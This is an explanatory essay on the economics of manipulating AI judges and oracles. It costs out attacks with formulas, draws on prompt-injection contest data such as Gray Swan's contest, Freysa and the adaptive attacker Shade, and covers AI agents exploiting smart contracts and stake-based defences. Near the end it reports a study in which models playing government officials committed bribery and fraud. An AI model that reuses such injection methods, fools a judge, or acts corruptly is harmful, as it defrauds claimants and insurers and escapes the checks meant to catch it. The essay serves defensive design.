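For the merchant who claimed for a flood that never happened, each attempt cost $2,500 including the expected penalty, and getting a wrong ruling cost $50,000. Suppose a gang spends $30,000 to find a way of presenting the forged papers that works nine times in ten, and the insurer pays at most $20,000 per claim. The average cost of attempts per wrong ruling then falls to $2,500 / 0.9, or about $2,778.

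| Wrong rulings | Search cost per ruling | Total cost per ruling | Gang's overall profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $32,778 | −$12,778 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $17,778 | $4,444 |
| 10 | $3,000 | $5,778 | $142,222 |
| 100 | $300 | $3,078 | $1,692,222 |

The limit makes a single false claim unprofitable, but the gang comes out ahead after the second. Halving the limit to $10,000 would only raise the number of false claims it needs to five. A limit on each claim therefore protects little without a limit on the total.

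Even if the insurer fixed the flaw the first time it caught a forger, the gang could still profit. If the insurer caught one forger in five, the first catch would come on the fifth attempt on average, and by then the gang would have made about $47,500. The insurer would have to catch about 44% of forgers for the gang to lose money on the search, and even that rate wouldn't be enough if the gang filed all its claims on the same day.

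This is an old point in computer security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, as long as the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

One attack can work on many language models with little change. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest run by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which people hid instructions in the emails, code and web pages that AI agents had to process. One template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions. The agents were doing office and programming tasks, so this is indirect evidence about AI judges, but judges also read documents from untrusted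 people.

Some attacks also worked on more than one model. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and tried them on the other models. They succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who has beaten the most resistant member of a panel may therefore need much less work to beat the rest. Successful attacks did not always work again, even on the same model, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models. If the gang's method worked only half the time, the second term in the formula would be $5,000, still far below the limit.

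AI agents that steal money also gain from reusing an attack. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents attack smart contracts in a simulator. In one case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for other places where the same flaw applied.

### What a message to Freysa was worth

People paid a fee for each message to Freysa, the model that guarded a prize pool, so its records show what an attack cost. If every message had a 1 in 482 chance of winning, someone paying the final fee of about $450 per message would have needed 482 messages on average, spending about $217,000 to win $47,316.

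The 481 failed messages before the winning one had shown what the model would refuse, so the winner wasn't guessing. At the final fee, a message was worth sending if its author thought it had better than a 1 in 105 chance of winning. At the published rate of increase, the 482 fees add up to about $53,000, so the players as a group paid more than the prize. But each player sent only two or three messages on average, and the losers paid most of the fees for a search that won one person the prize.

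The $217,000 figure has other weaknesses. Even if every message had had the same chance of success, a first success on the 482nd attempt would be statistically compatible with a chance of anything from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 19,000. The messages also differed enormously in quality, so the average is a poor guide to the best one. Some players may have had another reason to pay, since The Block reports that if time ran out, the last person to write was generally promised a larger share of the pool.

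For the second round, the developers capped the fee at $20 because the first round's prices had discouraged people from playing. With a prize of $12,920, a $20 message would break even with a 1 in 646 chance of success. High fees had limited the number of attempts, but an attacker who could adapt the first winner's trick no longer needed many tries.

### Bounties as a price

Schechter defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it, and proposed measuring it by offering rewards for flaws. If someone sells you a working attack for $10,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $10,000. To find a lower bound, the system's owner offers a reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. The cost to break is then presumably at least the reward, because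 anyone who could find another flaw for less would have reported it.

The owner can avoid overpaying by starting with a small reward and raising it slowly. The person who can find a flaw at the lowest cost would like to wait for a bigger reward but can't wait long, because the person with the next-lowest cost may claim it first.

In Freysa's first round, somebody found an attack for the prize on offer, and in the second, somebody did it for a prize about 73% smaller. These prizes are upper bounds on the payment needed to attract a successful attack, since the players might have done it for less.

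The lower bound is much weaker, especially for an AI judge. Unlike a programmer who corrects a faulty line of code, an operator who blocks a misleading phrase can't know that the fault is gone, because its paraphrases are not blocked. Reports of flaws may therefore never stop for good. Schechter also assumes that the finder earns more by reporting a flaw than by selling it. The gang's method was worth about $1.7 million over a hundred claims, so a $50,000 bounty would not have persuaded a dishonest finder to report it.

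An unclaimed bounty may mean only that nobody competent tried. It is more informative if the operator publishes the number of attempts. When *N* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/*N* (with 95% confidence), so 300 failures suggest a rate below 1%. But 300 copies of the same bad idea are closer to one attempt than to 300. The result also depends on how much the participants could see. Willison is sceptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden, and a thief who later obtained the prompt would have an advantage over the bounty hunters.

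### Counting attempts in a paid contest

Contests avoid the problem of having no participants. Gray Swan's contest offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 people, who made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is $4.63 in prizes per success, which badly understates what a thief would have to pay to hire them. Participants averaged 585 attempts and $86 in prizes each, and people also enter contests for fun and reputation.

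The number of attempts is a better guide. Attackers succeeded about once in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt meant paying $50 to file a claim, a wrong ruling would cost about $10,000 from Claude and $600 from Gemini. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so attackers did not run out of ideas. On several models, successes came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because attackers had found a method and started to reuse it.

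Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A claimant would often know less. But the contest was harder than deceiving a judge in one way, because most successful attacks had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer.

Attack success varies widely between cases, which an average doesn't show. Nobody beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a separate Gray Swan test, where very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance would grow to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The lower observed rates suggest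 that some cases were easy and others close to impossible for that attacker. Someone who can choose which claim to file will choose an easy one, so an operator should estimate the cost of corruption separately for each type of case and use the lowest figure.

Vulnerability to attack can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that in early 2026, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

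### Has AI made the search cheaper?

The best data on attack costs come from smart contracts, because a simulator can show exactly how much money an attacker could take by exploiting a flaw. Smart contracts are fixed code, so these data show how much it costs to search for flaws automatically, but not how easily an AI judge would fail.

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in all, and the agent found two contracts it could steal from. On average, each discovery cost $1,738 and was worth $1,847, a profit of $109. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a thief independently used it to take about $1,000. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process to produce a working attack fell by 70.2%, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times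 as many attacks.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 200 contracts that thieves had already robbed. The most successful agent, running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated money at a cost of $2.39 per contract. The researchers had told the agents which function was faulty and what type of fault it had, so the $2.39 covers only exploiting a known flaw. Xiao and colleagues' $1,738 includes all the contracts where the agent found nothing, so much of the difference is the cost of searching.

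Agents that spent more were not more successful. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at a cost of 37 cents per contract, while one running Gemini 3.1 Pro took $10.7 million at $14.92 per contract. The GPT-5.5 agent scored lower on fixing flaws (23.4%) than on exploiting them (43.7%), though the two tests used different sets of contracts.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, found that Claude Mythos Preview could steal from all 12 contracts in a test set drawn from thefts reported after 1 January 2026, taking a simulated $35 million. The amount that successive Claude models could steal had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate is a poor measure of the cost of finding flaws, because a few rich contracts can dominate the total. The more relevant finding is that models now do work that used to need a specialist, which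 removes one of an attacker's largest expenses.

An automated search depends on quick feedback. With a simulator, the agent learns within seconds whether a theft worked, and a private copy of an AI judge would give equally quick feedback. If the attacker can learn only by filing real claims, cheap computing lowers the cost of an attack much less.

### Do newer models hold out longer?

Models have become harder to corrupt with known attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of them successful, against 22 models. Within ten attempts, attacks succeeded almost every time against most of the models. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 1.0% within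 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from any other company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor on every test of this kind.

Experts also need longer to get past some safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart. That figure applies to certain types of malicious request, not to misleading a judge. The institute still found a weakness in every system it tested.

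The low scores depend on which attacks the testers replay. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a failure rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September system card used more scenarios and 670 additional attacks, and reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

Attackers who adapt succeed far more often. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves through training, and allowed it 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. An earlier version succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.7% against Claude Opus 5. Against the same models, a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 19.5% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.9% against Opus 5. If each attempt cost $50, the average cost of a success against Sonnet 5 would have fallen from about $16,700 to $257.

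The stronger version of Shade beat Claude Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and 57% of its attempts succeeded. Adding a detector for injected instructions cut that success rate to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. A detector like this raises the number of attempts an attacker needs, which helps much only if each attempt costs the attacker money.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they face and may be detected if they try repeatedly. Those obstacles are smaller for an AI judge whose model and instructions are public.

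A safety filter passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter decided which ones it received. The cost of corruption depends on the weakest model that might answer, so an operator who switches to an older model when the main one is busy or declines a case should estimate the cost from the older one.

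## How much money may one judge control?

Liu and colleagues use the condition for economic security to derive a formula for how much of their own money judges must stake when they vote. An AI judge has nothing to lose, so its designers must instead limit how much money it controls.

### The stake behind one vote

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that starts when someone challenges the reported outcome of a prediction market. The protocol estimates the most that an attacker could gain from a wrong settlement, and the vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake to the market. Traders get their money as soon as the vote decides the outcome, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a further period. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. The reviewer can take the stake of voters who backed a false answer and use it to compensate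 the traders who lost, but does not reverse the settlement.

Let *π* be the attacker's maximum gain, *α* the corruption threshold and *W* the total stake that voters commit. An attacker must control at least *αW* to decide the outcome, and loses that amount on review. The attack cannot make a profit if *αW* is at least *π*, so the market needs

*W* ≥ *π*/*α*.

If the gain is at most $650,000 and the threshold is 65%, voters must commit $1 million. At a 50% threshold, they must commit $1.3 million. Raising the threshold makes each dollar of stake protect more money, but it also makes obstruction easier, as it did at UMA.

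The formula holds only if the reviewer takes all the stake used in the attack. If the penalty were a fraction *s* of that stake, the required stake would rise to *π*/(*αs*). At UMA's penalty of 0.1%, the same market would need $1 billion in stake. Even that would not deter an attacker who expected to win, because UMA penalises only the losing side.

UMA once had a similar rule. Its older documentation required the voting tokens in use to be worth more than twice the total profit from corrupting every contract the oracle served, because an attacker would have to buy 51% of them. Token holders compared the two figures by hand and were supposed to raise fees if the margin became too small. Risk Labs used the fees to buy and destroy tokens, which was meant to push up the price. But an attacker can resell the tokens after the vote, so the attack costs only the difference between the purchase and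 resale prices. Someone who buys $1 million of tokens, corrupts a vote and sells them for $900,000 has spent $100,000.

### Why the same stake cannot count twice

Voters would like to back several markets with the same stake, which is called restaking. Other blockchain services already use restaking, with more than $20 billion of stake according to *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025). But it lets participants attack several services together and lose their stake only once.

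Suppose ten voters each commit the same $100,000 to two markets. An attacker could gain $390,000 from either market, and the threshold is 65%, so each market requires $600,000. Each has $1 million behind it, so both pass the test.

Now seven of the voters conspire. They control 70% of the vote in each market. If they corrupt one market, they gain $390,000 and lose up to $700,000. If they corrupt both, they gain $780,000 and still lose at most $700,000, for a profit of at least $80,000.

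Liu and colleagues prevent this with a limit on each voter's load. They divide every market's required stake among its voters in proportion to what each has committed there, then add up each voter's shares. For a voter with a total stake of *σ*, who commits *w*₁ to a market that requires *r*₁ and has *W*₁ behind it, and so on for other markets, the condition is

*r*₁*w*₁/*W*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂/*W*₂ + … ≤ *σ*.

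Each of the ten voters supplies a tenth of the stake in both markets, so each voter's load is $60,000 + $60,000 = $120,000. That exceeds the $100,000 each has, so the protocol would postpone one market. With two more voters of the same size, each voter's load would fall to $100,000. Attackers would then need 65% of $1.2 million, or $780,000, which is the most they could gain.

The load limit is cautious, because some combinations that fail it are safe. If a single voter owned the whole $1 million, corrupting both markets would cost that voter all of it for a gain of $780,000. But Liu and colleagues prove that no allocation of stakes lets a set of markets pass both tests if their requirements add up to more than all the voters' stakes combined. The same limit applies when voters must keep a separate stake for each market. Restaking lets voters commit more to a market than it needs without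 using up their capacity elsewhere, but it does not increase the total protection. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) similarly warns that attacking two services that share an operator can be profitable, because the operator's stake counts only once against the combined gain.

### Paying voters to check the evidence

Large stakes protect a market only if their owners vote. Reading the rules and the evidence takes about as long for someone with $1,000 staked as for someone with $1 million. Under UMA's rules, a voter with $1,000 staked loses $1 by missing a vote. If the question takes 20 minutes to investigate and the voter values that time at $12 an hour, investigating costs $4, so missing the vote is cheaper.

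Liu and colleagues would therefore divide a fixed reward for each market among the voters in proportion to their stakes, rather than pay a fixed rate per dollar staked. In their example, a market needs only $10 of stake. One voter has $100 and would put 90 cents' worth of effort into checking, while another has $1,000 and would put in $5 worth. The lowest rate that attracts either voter is half a cent per dollar, which attracts the larger one and costs $5. A fixed reward of $1 attracts only the smaller voter, because the larger one could earn at most 91 cents by joining.

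This scheme is weak because it pays people for voting whether or not they have checked anything. In the model, checking and voting are a single act, so everyone who votes knows the right answer. Real voters could copy the market's odds or a large voter's opinion and collect the same reward. Recruiting one or a few large voters is also often the cheapest way to meet the stake requirement. A market could then satisfy the formula with a single voter in control, and traders would depend on the reviewer to catch a false ruling.

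### The simulation on 3,029 disputed markets

Liu and colleagues used 3,029 Polymarket markets that had gone to a UMA vote to test whether such a system could work at a realistic size. They treated each market's open interest, the value of positions still awaiting settlement, as the attacker's maximum gain. They set the threshold at 65% and used the dollar value of the stakes UMA voters held at the time.

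In 24 of the markets, the required stake was larger than all the stake that existed. For the other markets, the researchers calculated the smallest reward that would attract enough voters. They had no data on how much checking costs, so they assumed three different average costs and simulated each market 1,000 times under each.

| Average cost of checking, per voter | What it represents | Reward sufficient for 99% of markets | Reward sufficient for 99% of batches |
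|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A quick check with AI help | about $20 | about $200 |
| $1 | 5 minutes of human work | about $120 | about $1,002 |
| $4 | 20 minutes of human work | about $480 | about $4,009 |

The third column treats every market as if it were the only one open. The last column groups markets that UMA's voters decided in the same round and uses a more cautious method, which explains part of the increase. A forfeited UMA bond of $750 would cover the reward for 99% of single markets even in the most expensive scenario.

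These rewards don't account for the return voters lose while their money is locked up. At 5% a year, locking up $1 million for the simulation's 48 hours costs $274, while locking up $10,000 costs less than $3. The rewards are therefore most likely to be too low for the largest markets.

The 24 failures are only 0.8% of the markets, but they had the most money at risk relative to the available stake, so they probably held a much larger share of the money. The count also leaves out shortages that arise when several markets need the same stake. All the UMA tokens that existed in May 2026 were worth roughly $46 million. Even if holders had staked all of them and fully exposed them to slashing, they could have protected only about $30 million of potential gains at a time under the formula.

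The result depends most on three assumptions. One is that every market has a clear correct answer. In a dispute like the one over Zelensky's suit, a reviewer would have no fair basis for deciding whose stake to take. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee.

The second assumption is that the appeal process is reliable. Occasional random failures would do little damage. If one manipulated result in ten escaped punishment, the market in the first example would need $1.11 million of stake instead of $1 million. But no amount of stake would be enough if an attacker could bribe the reviewer.

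The third assumption is that open interest measures an attacker's possible gain, but it can be too high or too low. It usually overstates the gain from inside the market, because an attacker would have to own every losing contract to collect all of it. But trading can continue during a dispute, so an attacker could open new positions after the protocol has calculated the required stake. The platform would have to stop new positions at that point or recalculate the stake before the vote. Open interest also leaves out bets placed elsewhere.

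### Why a vote cannot punish its own majority

The economist Eric Budish has studied whether a voting system could do without the reviewer and punish attackers automatically. He studied this for blockchains, which also depend on a majority behaving honestly. In Bitcoin, computers compete to add new transactions, and anyone with most of the computing power can rewrite recent ones. *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) derives the cost of preventing this from two conditions. First, competition leads honest participants to spend about as much on computing as the system pays them. Second, an attacker must outspend them for as long as the attack lasts. The system must therefore always pay honest participants enough that outspending them costs more than the attack is worth.

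The cost of deterring an attack grows in proportion to the attacker's possible gain. In Budish's main scenario, deterring an attack worth $1 billion would cost $2.6 trillion a year. He compares this with a bank that relies entirely on guards. An ordinary bank can also rely on the police, who protect many banks at once, and on the threat of prison, which costs little when it deters people.

The cost falls sharply if attackers lose their capital as well as their running expenses, by about 2,500 times in an illustrative calculation for Bitcoin. This is the economic argument for slashing, but a large enough attacker may be able to prevent the punishment. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) prove in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that a blockchain can confiscate an attacker's stake without harming honest holders if the attacker has less than two thirds of the total, the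 honest holders stay active, and messages arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with one third can sell everything before anyone discovers the fraud. The stake must therefore stay locked until the honest participants have had time to identify the attacker and agree on the punishment, which may take days or weeks.

To make a blockchain accept two conflicting records, attackers have to sign both, and the two signatures prove their guilt. But a voter who falsely says that a warehouse flooded signs only one statement, and nothing on the blockchain contradicts it, so somebody has to check the warehouse. For rulings about the outside world, slashing can therefore be no more reliable than the person or system that decides who lied.

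### Setting a cap for an AI judge

Instead of requiring a minimum stake, the designers of an AI judge can limit the award. Let *v* be the largest amount the judge may award in one case. An attacker spends *F* to find a method that works with probability *p*, then uses it *m* times before the operator notices and stops paying. As before, each attempt costs *K*, and with probability *d* it leads to a penalty *B*. The attacker's average profit is

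*m*(*pv* − *K* − *dB*) − *F*.

This is zero or less when

*v* ≤ (*F*/*m* + *K* + *dB*)/*p*.

For the gang that files false flood claims, *F* is $30,000, *p* is 0.9, and each attempt costs $500 plus an expected penalty of $2,000. The highest safe cap then depends on how many claims the gang can file before the insurer stops paying.

| False claims before payments stop | Highest safe cap per claim | Cap if no penalty can be collected |
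|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36,111 | $33,889 |
| 2 | $19,444 | $17,222 |
| 10 | $6,111 | $3,889 |
| 100 | $3,111 | $889 |

The operator therefore has to limit *m* as well. The insurer could, for example, let the model approve no more than ten flood claims between audits, or stop automatic payments once they reach a set total. If attempts are free and nobody can collect a penalty, the condition simplifies to *mv* ≤ *F*/*p*. The gang could then profit from the search if more than $33,333 in total was exposed to its method, regardless of the number of claims.

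The total has to include every case on which the same attack would work, even if different companies handle them. Suppose ten insurers use the same model and each stops after ten false claims. Each might calculate a safe cap of $6,111, but the gang can file 100 claims across all ten, which lowers the safe cap to $3,111. No insurer could discover this from its own records. A company that sells the model to all of them might be able to set a joint limit.

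*F* is the most uncertain number in the formula. If better tools cut the gang's search cost from $30,000 to $3,000, the cap for ten claims would fall from $6,111 to $3,111. Such a drop is plausible, given how much the automated attacker Shade improved with longer training. A cap based on last year's tests could therefore be far too high. Operators should set the cap well below the calculated limit and repeat the tests whenever attackers gain better tools.

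### Delaying payment and diverting large cases

Delaying payment gives auditors time to find a wrong ruling while the operator still has the money. If they find a share *q* of wrong rulings before payment, the attacker's chance of being paid falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*). An audit that caught half of them would double the safe cap for ten claims to $12,222. A delay also lets the insurer compare claims that arrived weeks apart and notice when several use the same wording or photographs.

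Without an audit, waiting would achieve almost nothing, because someone who has already fooled an AI judge pays nothing to wait. Delay is valuable by itself in Bitcoin, where an attacker has to keep paying for computing power. Budish finds that the security payment needed for each new block of transactions falls from 5% of the value of an attack to 0.09% when the attack has to last a week instead of two hours.

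Honest claimants bear some of the cost of delay. Holding a $6,000 payment for 30 days costs about $25 in interest at 5% a year, but a merchant with a flooded warehouse may need the money much sooner. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by paying traders immediately and locking the voters' stake instead. If nobody has put up a stake behind an AI judge's ruling, the operator can hold back only the payment.

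Cases above the cap have to go to another judge. If a market needed more stake than all the voters had, Liu and colleagues would send it directly to their reviewer. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) instead selects cases by type. It has extended its AI arbitrator from construction to commercial disputes, but still accepts only two-party cases that need no hearing, and both parties must agree, according to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*. Restricting the type of case can keep out evidence that the model handles badly, but it does not limit the gain from manipulating the model, because a construction dispute decided on documents can be worth thousands or millions of dollars.

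A limit on the value of each claim gives people a reason to split large claims. A merchant who wants $60,000 could file ten claims of $6,000, each below a cap of $6,111. To prevent this, the insurer would have to add together claims that arise from the same event or go to the same owner, which it could do only if it knew who its customers were. On a platform with anonymous accounts, the operator would have to rely on the overall limit.

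### Bets the designer cannot see

All these calculations need an estimate of the attacker's gain, but Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015) recognised that they could not measure it for Augur, their early prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain. *Augur* calls outside markets parasitic if they copy Augur's rulings without paying its fees. An attacker could profit from every bet in Augur and in all the parasitic markets. Because some of those markets might be private, the paper concludes that nobody could ever be certain that Augur's oracle was secure.

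They then worked out what security would require if the outside bets were limited. Augur's last resort in a dispute is to split into versions, one for each possible answer. People who own its token, REP, choose a version and move their tokens there permanently. The version that receives the most tokens within 60 days decides the outcome. Tokens in a false version should become worthless, because traders would avoid an oracle that had given a false answer.

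Let *S* be the share of all tokens that honest owners move to the true version. Attackers have to move at least as many to a false one, and lose their value. If *M* is the market value of all REP, the attack costs *SM*, so it is unprofitable when

*M* > (open interest in Augur + open interest elsewhere)/*S*.

If *S* is above one half, the attack is impossible because too few tokens remain. Peterson and colleagues assumed that at least 20% of tokens would move to the true version and that outside bets would be at most half as large as Augur's own. The tokens must then be worth 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 times the open interest in Augur. If outside bets were three times as large as Augur's own, the multiple would be 20.

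The formula also depends on false tokens becoming worthless. If they kept half their value, an attack would cost half as much and the required multiple would double to 15. Polymarket kept using UMA after the minerals ruling, which is a reason to doubt that false tokens would lose all their value. However, UMA did not split into competing versions, so traders had no honest copy to move to.

Augur was designed to raise its fees automatically when its REP tokens were worth too little, in the hope of increasing their price and discouraging new bets. But higher fees also give traders a reason to move to parasitic markets, where their bets still add to an attacker's gain but no longer bring in fees for REP holders. Augur adjusted its fees only once a week, too slowly for a sudden rush of bets on a popular sporting event. Peterson and colleagues hoped that speculators would see the rush and buy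 REP before the fees changed.

An insurer faces the same difficulty if people can bet on its decisions. A cap of $6,111 offers little protection when the merchant can win $300,000 from side bets. Adding a fixed percentage for outside bets would not solve this, because the size of a bet need not depend on the size of the claim. Most warehouse claims will never attract a betting market, but rulings about wars, elections or famous people easily could.

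Delay may not help either, because the outside market might settle as soon as the AI judge announces a ruling and pay the bettor before the auditors finish. The operator could keep provisional rulings private until the audit is over, but anyone who saw them early could then trade on them.

### Attackers who want to cause damage

The condition for economic security compares two sums of money, so it cannot rule out an attack by somebody who is willing to lose money. For example, a competitor might want to ruin an insurer's reputation, or a government might want to discredit a court. Other attackers could profit from the damage itself. Budish points out that an attacker could bet on a fall in Bitcoin's price and then attack Bitcoin to cause one. Bitcoin futures, which allow such bets, had about $24 billion of open interest across the major cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024.

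Someone who had bet against an insurer's shares could likewise afford to lose money on every false claim. The caps would not deter this person, but they would limit how much the insurer paid out. With a cap of $6,111 per claim and automatic payments stopping after ten claims, the direct loss could not exceed $61,110.

Caps don't protect against an attacker who wants to stop the judge from working. Budish notes that holders of more than a third of Ethereum's stake can halt transactions for a long time without falsifying any. An attacker might similarly stop an AI judge by filing more appeals than the human reviewers can handle. Requiring a bond for each appeal makes this more expensive, but a bond high enough to deter a rich attacker could also deter an honest claimant with little money.

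### When the stake loses value

Voters usually stake a token whose price changes, while the bets they decide are in dollars, so the stake can come to protect less money even if nobody attacks the token. If voters commit tokens worth $1 million and the price falls by 40%, the stake is worth $600,000 and, at a threshold of 65%, protects $390,000 instead of $650,000. Liu and colleagues found that the dollar value of UMA's stakes declined after 2025, and that on some dates the voters could not have secured even one market with $5 million in open interest.

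A fall in the token's price caused by the attack does not make the attack cheaper, unless the attackers also bet on the fall. Any tokens they lose cost them what they could have sold them for before the attack. But the fall does reduce the compensation for traders, who receive slashed tokens at the lower price.

Shared stakes can spread a loss to markets that seemed well protected. In an example from *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024), three services are each worth 1 to an attacker, and three participants each have a stake of 1. Each participant backs a different pair of services, so each service has a stake of 2 behind it, twice what an attacker could gain there. If one participant's stake disappears, the other two can attack all three services together, gaining 3 and losing 2. The missing stake never backed one of those services, so an operator who checked only that service's stake would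 still have seen 2.

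## Who can be made to pay when the judge is a model?

A common way to deter bribery is to give officials something to lose. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying them more than they could earn elsewhere or requiring them to post a bond. Suppose someone offers an inspector $10,000 to ignore a violation, and the inspector's employer discovers one in four such bribes. If an inspector who is caught loses the job but keeps the bribe, refusing is worthwhile only if the job is worth at least $40,000 more than the next best one. With a bond, the inspector deposits $40,000 on joining and gets it back at retirement unless caught taking a bribe.

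An AI judge owns nothing it can forfeit. An operator could open a cryptocurrency wallet in the model's name and empty it after a wrong ruling, but whoever funded the wallet would bear the loss. Penalties therefore have to fall on people or companies: claimants, suppliers of evidence, voters, the operator, or an insurer.

### What each penalty deters

A bond that claimants forfeit if the judge rejects their claim deters people whose false claims usually fail. For the merchant whose $500 set of forged papers gets past the judge one time in twenty, a bond of about $4,740 would make a false $100,000 claim unprofitable even without other penalties. If the forgery worked nine times in ten, the bond would have to be $895,000 because the merchant would rarely lose it. Honest claimants would also forfeit their bonds whenever the judge wrongly rejected them. A fine after a later audit can be imposed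 even if the judge missed the forgery, but somebody has to find the claimant and collect the money.

The risk of losing future income may deter suppliers of evidence from falsifying it. If a surveyor expects to earn $40,000 from certifying damage and has a one in four chance of being caught, selling a false certificate would lose them $10,000 on average, so it isn't worth doing for $5,000. But this risk doesn't stop other people from tampering with the evidence. Météo-France gained nothing from the suspicious temperature readings in Paris, and fining it would at most make it guard its thermometers better.

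Human voters can lose their stakes, but this deters them from selling their votes only if someone outside the vote can punish the winning side.

An operator that has to pay for wrong rulings has a reason to test its model and stop employees from tampering with the instructions. The penalty has to cover wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments. Suppose the operator earns the same fee whatever the model decides, but owes $6,000 for each false claim it approves. Approving a claim with a 2% chance of being false costs it $120 on average and refusing costs nothing, so its cheapest policy is to refuse every claim. The operator also can't lose more than it owns, so a company with $1 million in assets has little more reason to prevent $50 million of wrong rulings than $1 million.

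A forger might also bribe the operator's staff or auditors. Polinsky and Shavell point out in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that bribery weakens other penalties because a bribe costs less than the penalty it avoids. If a forger facing a $10,000 fine can pay an auditor $4,000 to keep quiet, the fine deters no more than a $4,000 fine would. Punishing bribery helps even if some bribes continue. A one in four chance of a $12,000 fine for bribery would raise the forger's expected cost to $7,000.

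Insurance against wrong rulings compensates victims, but it doesn't reduce what a thief gains. It deters attacks only indirectly, if the insurer charges more to cover a poorly tested judge or refuses to cover it. The Chainlink 2.0 white paper describes policies that would pay automatically once a higher body had corrected a false report. A customer insured for more than they could lose could profit by causing an error and waiting for the correction, so the insurer would have to limit each policy to the customer's possible loss.

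### Can anyone bribe a model?

The offer of a bribe might change an AI judge's ruling even though the judge has no use for money. For example, the merchant could add a line to the claim promising $1,000 to flood victims if the model approves it. If such promises worked, corrupting the model would cost less than bribing an official, because the merchant would never have to keep them. Freysa released its prize after a player offered $100, but the player had already misled it about what the payment function did, so the case is evidence that a model can be deceived rather than bribed.

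Models have acted corruptly when playing officials in simulations. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (March 2026), Vedanta and Kumaraguru had AI agents run simulated governments, with each agent playing an institution such as the treasury or parliament. They compared three fictional systems. The "communist" system concentrated power in a central executive, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and formal roles for labour organisations, and the "federal" one separated the branches of government. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, examined 28,112 transcript segments for abuses of power.

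The table gives the share of runs in which it flagged at least one clear case of corruption, such as bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

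Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that were corrupt in nearly every run. Claude's results fit this well, since its corruption rate ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the system. But under the communist system, GPT-5 mini and Claude differed by 65 percentage points, more than either model varied between systems. The results therefore support the weaker conclusion that both matter. They also don't show that formal checks and balances help, because Claude did worst under the federal system, which had the most of them.

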